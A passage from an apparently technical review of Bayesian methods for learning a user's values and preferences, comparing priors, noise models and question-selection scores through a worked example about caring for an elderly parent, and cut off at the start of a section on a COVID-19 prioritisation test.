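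| Language model and number of user types | Shared model | Variational preference learning | With Kim and Kim's changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, two types | 49.8% | 74.8% | not tested |
| GPT-2, four types | 53.5% | 61.5% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two types | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, four types | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

With two user types, the method gained 25 percentage points in one paper and almost nothing in the other. Collapse explains only part of this difference, because the encoder was still active in the Llama run with two types. Kim and Kim's data also seems to have kept many comparisons on which both types agree, since the shared model scored 62.6%, and knowing the user helps less on those comparisons.

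Flipping all of a user's answers is also an easy way to test any encoder of this kind. If the posterior doesn't change, the system isn't using the answers. Xu and colleagues include the swap penalty in VISTA, which builds on variational preference learning, and then adjust each user's mean to fit that user's answers more closely.

High accuracy doesn't show that the encoder's uncertainty is right. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), which adapts the method, sets the variance of *z* to zero during evaluation, so its results test only the mean. An assistant also needs the variance to decide whether to ask another question.

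### Allowing for noisy answers

Bradley–Terry already allows for mistakes, but it needs a value for *β*, which is unknown for a new user. *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) proves that this can go wrong, and the following example adapts the proof to choosing a care home for a parent. A user gives price a weight of 0.1 and quality of care 0.9. Nearly every question offers her two equally good care homes at different prices, and she always picks the cheaper one. These answers show nothing about how she would trade price against quality. But a larger price weight makes each of them more probable under Bradley–Terry, so the estimated price weight climbs towards 1, and asking more such questions doesn't correct it.

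The proof depends on the update assuming the wrong amount of noise. The user never makes a mistake, but the update assumes *β* = 1, at which someone with her weights would pick the more expensive home almost half the time. Bayes' rule is not at fault, but the problem is still a practical one because any designer may guess *β* wrongly.

Their system, AMPLe, replaces the likelihood with

*L* = (1 − 2*γ*) × *P* + *γ*,

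where *P* is the Bradley–Terry probability of the answer with *β* set to infinity. *P* is then 1 for weights that agree with the answer and 0 for weights that contradict it, so *L* is 1 − *γ* or *γ*. With *γ* = 0.2, these are the 0.8 and 0.2 of the running example. The easy questions about price no longer move the estimate, because every possible set of weights agrees with the answers. A single real trade-off, in which she gives up four units of price for one of quality, shows that her price weight is below 0.2. The disadvantage is that the update treats mistakes as equally likely on close calls and easy questions.

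Oh and colleagues tested AMPLe on simulated users, setting each user's weights for qualities such as helpfulness and humour. About 10% of the users' answers were wrong in an assistant task and about 20% in a summarising task. The table shows how often AMPLe mispredicted comparisons after ten answers.

| Questions | Update | Assistant task | Summarising task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Ordinary | 5.5% | 14.1% |
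| Random | Modified | 11.0% | 21.8% |
| Chosen by the system | Ordinary | 5.8% | 24.3% |
| Chosen by the system | Modified | 4.0% | 8.7% |

With random questions, the modified update made about twice as many errors as the ordinary one in the assistant task and also did worse in the summarising task. It had overtaken the ordinary update by the 20th answer, but most new users will give fewer answers than that. At ten answers, the modified update helped only when the system also chose its questions. An assistant with a fixed questionnaire might therefore do better with ordinary Bradley–Terry and a reasonable guess at *β*.

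These results come from one hand-picked set of weights per task. Oh and colleagues chose users for whom many of the available questions were close calls, to make the differences between methods clear. The full method also did better when they tried a wider range of weights, but they did not test it with real people.

### Turning free text into evidence

When a user writes "I could never forgive myself if Dad were alone", the likelihood is the probability that a person with given weights would write those words. The assistant has no list of options from which to calculate it. In *GUIDE*, Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026) use a substitute that they call a quasi-likelihood.

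Their system, GUIDE, represents the posterior with 200 particles, each a complete set of weights with a probability attached. When the user chooses between two options, GUIDE updates these probabilities using the Bradley–Terry model. For free text, a language model gives what the user wrote a positive or negative score on every value dimension. The sentence about Dad might score high on family duty and zero on money. GUIDE converts the scores into a change in each particle's log-probability, so that particles with a high duty weight become more probable and the others less. Larger scores have more effect, up to a fixed limit. In the running example, limiting the change in the log-odds to ln 4 would stop any statement from counting for more than one forced choice.

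This puts text and choices into the same posterior, which is convenient for an assistant that takes both. But the size of each update from text depends on how a language model interprets it, not on how often people with given values write such things. A user with a dramatic style could therefore seem to hold stronger values than one who writes plainly.

Some statements can't be expressed as weights. For example, "Nothing more than an hour from my house" rules out a more distant option however good it is. GUIDE stores this as a hard rule and removes every option that breaks it before making a recommendation. For a softer tendency, GUIDE lowers the probability of particles that conflict with it, in proportion to the confidence in the tendency and the size of the conflict.

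Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on five simulated investors, each played by a language model, over 50 runs of 15 turns. The system had to find the best of 75 portfolios. The table shows the average regret, meaning the utility an investor lost by getting the recommended portfolio instead of the best one. OPEN is an earlier Bayesian system that asks only pairwise questions, about features a language model has proposed.

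| Turn | OPEN | GUIDE, pairwise questions only | GUIDE, all question types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.678 | 0.279 | 0.278 |
| 3 | 0.541 | 0.082 | 0.071 |
| 5 | 0.560 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.457 | 0.026 | 0.071 |
| 15 | 0.455 | 0.027 | 0.081 |

GUIDE did far better than OPEN, but little of its advantage came from the variety of its questions. The full version of GUIDE and a version that asked only pairwise questions had almost the same regret through turn 5, and by turn 15 the full version had three times as much. About 40% of the early advantage over OPEN came from a step that identifies which dimensions matter to the user. Without that step, regret at turn 1 was 0.44, with or without a prior from survey data.

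Tiwari and colleagues attribute the late rise to questions that looked informative but disturbed an already good estimate. Treating the newer answer types as stronger evidence than they are would have the same effect, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. It also can't isolate the effect of free text, because the full version added rules and direct comparisons of values at the same time. The simulated investors' utilities were weighted sums, as GUIDE assumes, so the test shows little about people whose values don't combine that way.

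### What the posterior justifies

If the prior and the likelihood are both right, 91% of the users who give two "duty" answers belong to the duty camp, and the assistant can use that probability to weigh the stakes. Suppose it can either recommend that the daughter stay or give neutral advice, and that a wrong recommendation does four times as much harm as a right one does good. It should then recommend staying only when the probability that the user belongs to the duty camp is above 0.80, which takes two "duty" answers.

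Suppose the questions are vaguer than the designer thought, and answers match a person's camp only 65% of the time. The correct probability after two "duty" answers is 0.70, so the assistant should stay neutral. But it still calculates 0.91 and recommends that the daughter stay. More answers would eventually reveal the right camp, because they still match it more often than not, whereas in the example with the care-home prices, more answers made the estimate worse.

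A posterior can also predict a user's answers well while being wrong about the reasons behind them. If a user rejects a duty to care for parents only because public care is good where she lives, the assistant will group her with people who see such care as a choice. It may predict her other answers about care correctly as long as public care stays good. If her father moves somewhere without home help, the same posterior could lead to bad advice.

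A developer can catch some of these errors by asking a third question. In the running example, the model predicts that 75% of users who give two "duty" answers will give a third. The actual figure will be about 56% if the questions are vague and answers match users' camps only 65% of the time, or about 64% if the first two questions were rewordings of each other. Checking how many users with a first "duty" answer also gave a second helps to tell these faults apart. The model predicts 64%, but vague questions would lower this to about 52%, and rewordings would raise it to nearly 100%.

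## Choosing where the prior comes from

The assistant in the running example starts with a 60/40 prior, but no source is given for those numbers. The prior matters most in the first few answers. Under the 60/40 prior, one "duty" answer makes the duty camp 73% likely. Under a 90/10 prior in favour of choice, the same answer makes it only 31% likely, and a second "duty" answer raises that to 64%.

A designer has four main options: assume nothing about the user, fit a model to real respondents, use a list of simulated respondents, or ask a language model how people trade one thing against another.

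### An uninformed prior

In the two-camp example, an uninformed prior is 50/50. Two "duty" answers then raise the probability of the duty camp to 94%, compared with 91% when the prior is the population's 60/40 split, so knowing the split hardly helps. When the assistant estimates weights instead of camps, the usual uninformed prior is a Gaussian with mean zero and the same standard deviation for every weight. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) uses this prior as the baseline for its own method.

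A prior centred on zero can favour some options over others, because it treats a user as equally likely to enjoy paying and to dislike it. Suppose three care homes differ only in price. People who dislike paying pick the cheapest and people who enjoy it pick the most expensive, so the prior gives the middle home the lowest probability. In two of the seven datasets that Arcanjo and colleagues used, this uninformed prior predicted choices less accurately than random guessing (26% against 35% in one, 22% against 25% in the other). A designer can avoid some of this by assuming that people prefer to pay less, but cannot safely make a similar assumption about family duty.

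### A model fitted to real respondents

If other people have already answered comparable questions, the standard method is hierarchical Bayes. It treats each person's weights *w*ᵢ as a draw from a population distribution,

*w*ᵢ ~ *N*(*μ*, Σ),

and estimates *μ*, Σ and every respondent's weights together. The mean *μ* holds the average weights. The covariance Σ describes how much people differ on each weight and which weights tend to go together. A new user starts from this distribution.

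Estimating people's weights and their spread together matters because each respondent gives only a few noisy answers. If the designer estimated each person's weights separately and then measured the spread, they would mistake some of the noise for real disagreement between people.

The estimated spread of weights in the population determines how far a new user's answers move her estimate. Suppose the average duty weight is 0.45, and her answers alone give an estimate of 0.75 with a standard error of 0.2. If duty weights in the population have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average and her answers count equally, and the combined estimate is 0.60. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the average counts four times as much as her answers, and the combined estimate is 0.51.

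The designer can also let the mean depend on facts about the user, such as her age or income. In the version Arcanjo and colleagues fit, these facts shift the mean but leave the covariance the same for everyone.

Hierarchical Bayes requires data from people in the new user's population who have done a similar task. An assistant in a new country or with a new set of questions may not have such data.

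### A list of simulated respondents

Wang and colleagues replace the Gaussian with a list of 2,058 personas. Each is a written profile of a real American who answered more than 500 questions about background, psychology and economic behaviour for an earlier project. Before any user arrives, the researchers give GPT-5-mini, a language model from OpenAI, every profile with every survey question and ask for the probability of each possible answer. These probabilities form a table, where *μ*(*θ*, *i*, *y*) is the probability that persona *θ* gives answer *y* to question *i*.

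The system treats a new user as one of these personas, without knowing which. After her answers *y*ᵢ, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(*θ* | answers) ∝ *P*(*θ*) × Π *μ*(*θ*, *i*, *y*ᵢ),

where the product runs over the questions she answered. As with the two camps, this needs no approximation. To predict another answer, the system averages the personas' probabilities for that answer, weighted by the posterior.

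The running example uses the same model with two personas. The next example has three, all equally likely at first, and a user who gives a "duty" answer to question 1.

| Persona | Chance of "duty" on question 1 | Prior | Posterior | Chance of "duty" on question 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.1 |

The predicted chance of "duty" on question 2 rises from 0.50 to 0.65. If the designer later adds a question, the language model can supply the personas' probabilities for it immediately, whereas an adaptive test needs many people's answers before the question can be used.

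#### The test on the World Values Survey

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 91 four-option questions and 88,459 respondents from WorldValuesBench. They picked five questions at random as targets and let each method use the answers to up to 86 others. For comparison, they built four adaptive tests and calibrated them on the answers of more than 70,000 training respondents.

Each method's score is its log loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the method gave to the answer the person chose. Lower is better, and giving each of four options 25% scores 1.386. The table shows results for 17,692 other respondents and includes only the better adaptive test of each type.

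| Method | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions | 86 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personas, questions chosen for each user | 1.019 | 1.006 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Personas, random questions | 1.033 | 1.022 | 1.010 | 0.998 |
| Adaptive test with three traits | 1.044 | 1.033 | 1.015 | 1.006 |
| Adaptive test with one trait | 1.074 | 1.067 | 1.046 | 1.005 |

The personas predicted answers slightly better than the adaptive tests did, however many questions were asked. After five questions, their log loss was 1.019, which corresponds to a typical probability of 36.1% for the right answer, against 35.2% for the better adaptive test. The personas were also ahead when questions were chosen at random, so better question selection doesn't explain the whole lead. On simulated users whose answers came from the persona model, the lead after five questions was three times as large.

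Wang and colleagues fitted the prior weights *P*(*θ*) to the training respondents, so this was not a test of a language model's knowledge alone. They repeatedly calculated the probability that each persona matched each respondent, then averaged these probabilities to get new weights. Personas who resembled few real respondents ended up with little weight. Only the simulated users got equal weights. An assistant without any respondents would have to use equal weights too, and would probably do worse than the table suggests.

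The personas are also all American, while the survey is international. Reweighting can give more weight to the personas who answer most like people in China, but it can't add kinds of people the list leaves out. And since the survey's results are public, GPT-5-mini may have been trained on some of them.

A shorter list of personas works almost as well. When Wang and colleagues merged similar personas into 200 groups, log loss after five questions barely changed (1.004 against 1.003 on a sample of 10,000 respondents), and with 50 groups it was 1.012. Asking for full probabilities mattered much more. When they kept only each persona's most likely answer and allowed a 10% chance of any other, log loss rose to 1.218, because this gave unusual answers too little probability.

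### Trade-offs stated by a language model

Instead of imitating respondents, a language model can estimate the weights themselves. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024), in *AutoElicit*, did this for medical predictions. They described a task to a language model in 100 different wordings and asked each time for a mean *m*ₖ and standard deviation *s*ₖ for every weight. Their prior is a mixture of the 100 resulting Gaussians,

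*p*(*w*) = Σ *π*ₖ *N*(*w* | *m*ₖ, *s*ₖ²),

where *π*ₖ is the share given to wording *k*.

One of Capstick and colleagues' tasks was to detect urinary tract infections in people with dementia from sensors in their homes. With the language model's prior, a simple model needed about 15 labelled examples to reach an accuracy that took it 220 more days of the study to reach with an uninformed prior. The data were private, so the language model can't have memorised them. When they added three plain sentences of medical knowledge to the prompt, such as that people with an infection use the bathroom more, the prior shifted in the right direction.

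Weights in a choice model have no natural unit, so a language model has no basis for giving a strong sense of duty a weight of 0.3 rather than 3. Arcanjo and colleagues therefore ask for willingness to pay, such as how many Swiss francs a traveller would give to save an hour, and convert the answer into weights.

The same steps work for choosing a care home. Suppose the language model estimates that a user would pay 20 euros a month for every minute the home is closer. If one euro has a weight of −1, one minute has a weight of −20. Euros and minutes vary by different amounts, so the method then multiplies each weight by the standard deviation of its attribute across the available options and divides by the standard deviation of price. If prices have a standard deviation of 400 euros and distances one of 15 minutes, the weights become

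price: −1 × 400 / 400 = −1

distance: −20 × 15 / 400 = −0.75.

These two numbers are the prior means. Each weight also gets a standard deviation of 1. Arcanjo and colleagues chose this value using 100 Swiss travellers outside the test group and kept it for every dataset. At the prior means, the user has a 56% chance of choosing a home that is 400 euros cheaper but 15 minutes further away. Her real choices then update the weights in the usual way.

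If money isn't a sensible unit, the language model rates each feature from −100 to 100 instead. Arcanjo and colleagues needed ratings for credit cards because the actual terms are disguised in the public data. Ratings would probably also suit users who won't put a price on duty.

#### Results on seven datasets

The test covered seven public datasets, with 100 test users in each. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted a user's choices before seeing any of them. Every method except AutoElicit and the uninformed prior received details about the user, such as age and income. The last column gives the number of people a designer would have to survey before a hierarchical model fitted to their answers had a lower log loss than Agentic-Priors.

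| Choice | Uninformed | AutoElicit | Language model alone | Agentic-Priors | Hierarchical model, full data | Worth in surveyed users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swiss intercity travel | 26% | 69% | 57% | 63% | 70% | 10 |
| London trips | 22% | 23% | 44% | 62% | 78% | 18 |
| Cars, US | 34% | 49% | 48% | 52% | 64% | 7 |
| Cars, China | 36% | 46% | 42% | 44% | 50% | 6 |
| Electric or petrol car | 49% | 41% | 49% | 54% | 66% | 18 |
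| Beer | 35% | 27% | 48% | 48% | 54% | 38 |
| Credit cards | 51% | 66% | 56% | 63% | 75% | 12 |

Agentic-Priors beat the uninformed prior on every dataset, by 5 to 40 percentage points. The two largest gains, on Swiss travel and London trips, are somewhat inflated because the uninformed prior did worse than random guessing on those two datasets. Measured against random guessing, they would be about 27 and 37 points.

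The prior was worth between about 6 and 40 surveyed users in log loss, but at most about six in accuracy on every dataset except beer. Even a value of six can overstate how informative the prior is. For Chinese car buyers, it was no better than the uninformed prior in log loss, and it beat the smallest surveys only because hierarchical models fitted to so few people were badly overconfident.

AutoElicit did significantly better than Agentic-Priors on one dataset and worse on three. A prior can also improve accuracy while making the predicted probabilities worse. On American car buyers, AutoElicit was 15 points more accurate than the uninformed prior, but its log loss was higher (1.22 against 1.10). Its log loss was also higher on every other dataset except Swiss travel. Arcanjo and colleagues had to write a new prompt to adapt AutoElicit to choices, so another adaptation might have done better.

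User details significantly raised the accuracy of Agentic-Priors on only three of the seven datasets (Swiss travel, London trips and beer), by 7 to 15 points. They lowered it by 3 points on credit cards and made no clear difference on the other three. On five of the seven datasets, a prior built from the task description alone was worth about as many surveyed users in log loss as one that included user details. The language model seems to contain more information about what people in general want from a car than about what a married 45-year-old in a rural area wants.

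All seven datasets concern transport, cars, beer or credit cards. A question about saving an hour of travel has a definite unit and an obvious direction, since almost everyone prefers the shorter trip, but a question about whether a daughter should give up a job for her father has neither. Good results on the first kind of question are therefore weak evidence of how well the approach would work for moral or political values.

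#### Letting the language model predict directly

A designer could skip the weights and prompt the language model to predict the user's next choice from her details and earlier choices. Arcanjo and colleagues tried this in-context method with the same language model, and the "language model alone" column shows the results. The method was up to 18 points less accurate than Agentic-Priors before any choices were available, and it was never significantly more accurate. As choices were added, it fell further behind on four datasets, by up to 17 points.

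Capstick and colleagues had looked for the reason in an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo. They asked it to predict outcomes for invented patients and worked out which weights would produce those predictions. These weights were often close to zero and differed from those the model gave when asked for a prior. They then added real examples to the prompt and checked whether the implied weights changed as Bayes' rule requires. The weights did so for diabetes but not for heart disease. For two other diseases, the predictions no longer fitted a linear model well enough to check. Newer models may update more consistently, but the primary model in the 2026 comparison, Qwen3-32B with its reasoning switched off, still did worse than an explicit prior.

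#### How wide to make the prior

Language models are much worse at stating how uncertain they are about a user. When Arcanjo and colleagues asked models for a plausible range for each quantity, the models gave ranges so narrow that the user's choices barely moved the estimate. After six choices by Swiss travellers, log loss was 0.842, against 0.624 with the fixed standard deviation of 1. The researchers had to widen the ranges about 16-fold before the estimates adjusted to choices as quickly as they did with the fixed standard deviation.

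Asking the same question eight times and using the spread of the answers gave better first predictions (70% correct against 63%), but it didn't solve the problem, because log loss was still 0.765 after six choices. The spread came from randomness in how the model produces text, which has little to do with how much travellers differ.

A good mean improves the assistant's first guess, and a good covariance helps it learn from the answers. Arcanjo and colleagues replaced their prior's covariance with the hierarchical model's and kept the original mean. On credit cards, accuracy before any choice rose only from 63% to 64%, while the hierarchical model reached 74%. After 11 choices, the new covariance raised accuracy from 71% to 77.5%, almost level with the hierarchical model's 78%. The language model had supplied a fair mean but no usable covariance.

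### Evidence from choices between whole lives

Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) come closer to questions of value in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*. They asked Americans to choose between pairs of short life stories that differed in income, length of life, work and relationships. They gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs and told it to answer as an adult living in the US. They did this before publishing the human results, so the model can't have learned them in training.

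GPT-5.4 predicted a stranger's choice better than another person's choice did. It agreed with a person about 66% of the time, or 68% when it reasoned first, while two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time.

Part of the reason is that people's answers are noisy. When asked again about four weeks later, people made the same choice only 74% of the time, a correlation of 0.49. If people choose at random a share *ν* of the time, that correlation should equal (1 − *ν*)², which gives *ν* ≈ 0.30. The correlation between different people was only 0.22, and Abdel Haq and colleagues attribute the difference to real disagreement. They estimate that on an average pair, 80% of people truly prefer one life and 20% the other. GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in an estimated 86% of pairs, or 92% with reasoning, though the margin of error is more than 20 points either way.

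The majority's preference helps set a prior's mean, but the prior also has to allow for the 20% of people who don't share it. Asking GPT-5.4 the same question repeatedly won't reveal that minority the way a survey of many people would, because the model gave the same answer about 92% of the time.

The trade-offs implied by GPT-5.4's choices were less accurate than the choices themselves. Without reasoning, the implied value of longer life, measured in income, was 44% above the human figure, and the value of avoiding hardship at work was 32% below it. With reasoning, both were too high, by 126% and 75%. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that such estimates could serve as priors. A designer who uses them this way should allow for errors of this size, and shouldn't assume that a model that predicts choices better also gives more accurate trade-offs.

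Personal details again added little. Abdel Haq and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and then also their answers to eight questions about money, risk, hardship and long life. The correlation between the model's choices and the respondent's rose from 0.33 to 0.36 without reasoning and fell from 0.36 to 0.33 with it. The details changed many of the model's choices, but most of the changes did not bring them closer to the respondent's.

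### Matching the source to the data

If the parent-care assistant has no respondents, the best source depends on its questions. For choices between care homes with known prices and distances, stated trade-offs are easy to obtain and better supported by evidence. The designer should set the standard deviation and ignore the language model's ranges. For agree-or-disagree questions about duty and choice, a list of personas fits more naturally because it needs no prices and can represent separate camps, but its good results on real people depended on weights fitted to a large survey. Either prior can be badly wrong on contested values, so it should be wide enough for a few answers to overturn it.

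Arcanjo and colleagues combined their language model's mean with a covariance estimated from surveys of different sizes. With 25 or more respondents, using the survey's own mean instead gave an equal or better log loss on all seven datasets. A designer who can question a few dozen likely users should therefore survey them before spending much effort on prompts. With fewer than about ten respondents, the fitted model may be overconfident.

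A designer with thousands of respondents can use either a hierarchical model or personas with fitted weights. The hierarchical model learns from real people which values go together, and it is the safer choice if the questions will stay the same. Personas make more sense if the designer expects to keep adding questions.

An uninformed prior is worth considering when the users are unlike anyone the designer could survey or simulate. Its disadvantage in accuracy can also be short-lived. On London trips, electric cars and beer, it caught up with Agentic-Priors after a single observed choice, although its probabilities remained worse. A good prior helps an assistant much more when it must act after one answer than when it can ask ten questions.

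## Choosing the next question and deciding when to stop

An assistant that can ask only a few questions can choose each one based on the answers so far. It scores every unasked question, asks the highest-scoring one, updates the posterior with the answer, and repeats until a stopping rule applies. *Electronic Quality of Life Assessment Using Computer-Adaptive Testing* describes the same loop for medical questionnaires, where researchers call it computerized adaptive testing. The designer has to choose the scoring method and the stopping rule.

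### Information about the person's values

Expected information gain is the average reduction in entropy that a question is predicted to bring. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed it in 1956. For a question with possible answers *y*,

EIG = *H*[*P*(*v*)] − Σ *P*(*y*) *H*[*P*(*v* | *y*)].

With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits (1 bit is 0.693 nats). The 60/40 prior in the running example has an entropy of 0.971 bits. A "duty" answer, which has probability 0.44, would reduce this to 0.845, and a "choice" answer would reduce it to 0.592. The average weighted by probability is 0.703, so the question is expected to reduce entropy by 0.268 bits.

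The same quantity has a second form that doesn't require the posteriors:

EIG = *H*[*P*(*y*)] − Σ *P*(*v*) *H*[*P*(*y* | *v*)].

The first term is the assistant's uncertainty about the answer, here 0.990 bits. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the assistant knew the user's camp. This is 0.722 bits because people answer against their camp one time in five. The difference is again 0.268 bits. A good comparison is therefore one whose answer the model can't predict but the person can give clearly, as described in Stanford's slides.

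Leaving out the second term can be a serious mistake, because a yes/no question so ambiguous that everyone answers at random would get the highest possible score (1 bit) while revealing nothing. *Feedback-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Information Seeking in Goal-Oriented Conversations* (2025) scores yes/no questions by the first term alone. This is correct in its setting, where each remaining possibility determines the answer, but it wouldn't be for questions about values.

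The gain is an average over the possible answers, so a particular answer can increase uncertainty. For example, the entropy after two "duty" answers is 0.42 bits, and a "choice" answer would then raise it to 0.85 bits.

### Information about the answers that matter

Expected information gain counts information about any value, even one that has no bearing on the advice. Suppose the parent-care assistant could also ask whether the country should admit more immigrants. Assume that users split evenly on this question, answer in line with their real view 95% of the time, and hold views on immigration that are unrelated to their views on family duty. The immigration question then has an expected gain of 0.71 bits, compared with 0.27 for the question about the daughter's job, so the assistant would ask about immigration when the user wants advice about her father's care.

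Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, propose a score that avoids this, called expected predictive information gain. The designer specifies which future questions *x*\* matter and how often each comes up. The score is then the average information that the answer *y* to question *x* gives about the answers *y*\* to those future questions:

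EPIG(*x*) = average over *x*\* of [*H*(*y*\*) − *H*(*y*\* | *y*)].

If the assistant needs to predict another answer about parent care, the immigration question scores zero. The job question scores 0.09 bits, because a "duty" answer raises the chance of another "duty" answer from 0.44 to 0.64 and a "choice" answer lowers it to 0.29. This score is much less than 0.27 bits because the answer being predicted is itself noisy.

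| Question | Information about all the user's values | Information about her next answer on care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Should the country admit more immigrants? | 0.71 bits | 0 |
| Should the daughter turn down the job? | 0.27 bits | 0.09 bits |

In one of Bickford Smith and colleagues' simulations, the program could choose from 100,000 data points, many of them far from where it needed to make predictions. Choosing by expected information gain produced worse predictions than choosing at random, while the predictive score did well. In their three tests on images of handwritten digits, the predictive score's advantage was clearest when only the 1s and 7s mattered but the pool contained all ten digits.

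None of these tests involved people, but a general survey of values is a mixed pool of the same kind. Xu and colleagues took items from the World Values Survey that cover 15 topics, including religion, economics and security. In VISTA, they use the predictive score and estimate it for each unasked question with 64 samples from the user's posterior. This score takes more computation than plain information gain, in proportion to the number of future questions considered, but the difference hardly matters for a bank of a few hundred questions.

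### Information that could change a decision

Even a relevant answer is useless if the assistant would give the same advice whatever the user said. The expected value of information counts only the improvement in the decision:

EVOI = Σ *P*(*y*) × (expected utility of the best option after *y*) − (expected utility of the best option now).

As before, the assistant should recommend that the daughter stay only if the probability that the user is in the duty camp is above 0.80, and otherwise give neutral advice. The table's last column gives the value of the next question for this decision, as a fraction of the value of one right recommendation. For comparison, the fourth column shows how much the next question reduces the risk of error if the assistant only has to name the user's camp.

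| Answers so far | Probability of duty camp | Information gain (bits) | Reduction in risk of naming the wrong camp | Value for the recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.40 | 0.268 | 0.20 | 0 |
| One "duty" | 0.73 | 0.224 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Two "duty" | 0.91 | 0.092 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Three "duty" | 0.98 | 0.027 | 0 | 0 |

At the start, a single answer can't raise the probability above 0.73, so the assistant would stay neutral either way. After one "duty" answer, the next question is very valuable because another "duty" answer would justify a recommendation. After three "duty" answers, even a "choice" answer would leave the probability at 0.91. Information gain falls steadily because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

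Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, point out that often only a small part of the available information affects the decision. The disadvantage of choosing questions by their effect on the decision is that the designer has to list the possible decisions and put a value on each outcome. If the assistant will face many kinds of decision, predictive information gain is probably more practical.

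### Looking more than one question ahead

Two questions together can change the advice, so the zero in the table's first row is misleading. An assistant that looks only one question ahead would never ask the first. The assistant will recommend staying if both answers are "duty", which has probability 0.28. It needs the second question only if the first answer is "duty", so the plan takes 1.44 questions on average. The plan is worth 0.16 of a right recommendation on average, so it is worthwhile if the burden of each question is less than 0.11 of a right recommendation.

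The computation needed grows quickly as an assistant looks further ahead. With 131 two-answer questions, it has to consider 262 combinations of question and answer for one step, about 68,000 for two and 17.6 million for three. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) describes a compromise. The system shortlists the questions with the highest information gain and simulates several continuations of the interview after each one. Within each continuation, it picks questions by one-step information gain. It then asks the shortlisted question whose continuations brought the most information on average. This method found better long-term strategies than one-step choice but needed more computation.

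Vendrov and colleagues found a weakness of one-step choice in a simulation with film ratings. Searching all pairs of films for the pair with the highest one-step value reduced regret most over the first two questions, but it needed six questions to bring regret down to a tenth of its initial level. A crude method, which drew two possible users from the posterior and asked about the favourite film of each, needed five. The difference is small, so one-step choice is often good enough, provided that no threshold makes the first question appear to have no value.

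Even one step is slow when each question is a comparison between two of the options. The 1,682 films form 1.4 million pairs, and the exhaustive search took more than a day. Vendrov and colleagues' own method allows films to have any combination of attributes, including combinations no real film has. It starts with two such imaginary films and uses gradient ascent, repeatedly changing their attributes in the direction that most increases the value of the question. It then finds the real film it would recommend after each possible answer, and asks the user to compare those two.

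Two versions of this method took 0.9 and 2.6 seconds per question on the films, and 0.9 and 2.5 seconds on a million books with fewer simulated users. But on a sample of 200,000 books, the method was competitive only when it started from the favourites of simulated users. An assistant with a fixed list of questions doesn't need this, but one that builds comparisons from thousands of flats or care homes might.

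### Fisher information in adaptive tests

Adaptive tests usually describe a person with a number *θ*, such as her position on a scale from individual choice to family duty. They score questions by Fisher information, which measures how precisely an answer locates *θ*. In the Rasch model it is

*I* = *p*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the probability of a given answer at the current estimate of *θ*. This is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 but only 0.09 at *p* = 0.9, so nearly three questions of the second kind are needed to match one of the first. The information from separate answers adds up, and the standard error of the estimate is approximately

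SE = 1 / √(*I*₁ + *I*₂ + … + *I*ₙ).

When a person has several weights, the information is a matrix, and the designer has to reduce it to one number. Stanford's slides list three ways to do so. A-optimal design minimises the average variance of the weights, D-optimal design shrinks the whole region of plausible weights, and E-optimal design improves the least certain direction. For a comparison of two options whose attributes differ by *x*, the D-optimal score is

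log(1 + *p*(1 − *p*) *x*ᵀΣ*x*),

where Σ is the current covariance of the weights and *x*ᵀΣ*x* is the variance of the difference in utility between the options. Each answer reduces this variance for similar comparisons, so the assistant moves on to other values without a separate rule against repetition.

Fisher information and expected information gain both favour questions whose answers have a probability near 50%. In Fisher information, *p* is the chance that a person with the estimated values gives the answer, so a *p* near 0.5 means that she is torn. In expected information gain, the answer can also be uncertain because the assistant doesn't know her values yet. A test that relies on Fisher information will keep asking people the questions they find hardest, so it needs an "undecided" option more than most tests do, given what Flanigan and Si found about forced choices. Such a test also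 depends on a single estimate of *θ*, which is unreliable after one or two answers.

### Minimax regret

All the scores so far need a probability distribution or at least an estimate of the person's values. Minimax regret needs neither. The assistant keeps a set *W* of all the weights that are consistent with the answers, without treating any as more probable than others. The largest regret of an option *a* is the most that the user could lose by getting *a* instead of her best option:

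*R*(*a*) = max over *w* in *W* and options *b* of [*u*(*b*; *w*) − *u*(*a*; *w*)].

The assistant recommends the option with the smallest *R*. It asks the question that reduces this smallest value most, assuming the least helpful answer.

Suppose a user gives family duty a weight of *w*, from 0 to 1, and individual choice a weight of 1 − *w*. There are three plans for her father.

| Plan | Score on duty | Score on choice | Utility | Largest regret |
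| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He moves in with her | 1 | 0 | *w* | 1 |
| He picks a care home | 0 | 1 | 1 − *w* | 1 |
| A live-in nurse | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Before asking any questions, the assistant would recommend the nurse. If it asks the user to choose between moving in and the care home, the plan she picks will have a largest regret of 0.1. If it asks her to choose between moving in and the nurse, and she picks the nurse, the smallest possible value of *R* is still 0.2. So it should first ask about the two extreme plans, moving in and the care home.

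The resulting guarantee holds whatever the user's weights are, which is attractive when the designer has no trustworthy prior. But the method counts an implausible set of weights as much as a likely one, and its basic version doesn't allow for mistaken answers.

#### A test with people: COVID-19 patient prioritisation

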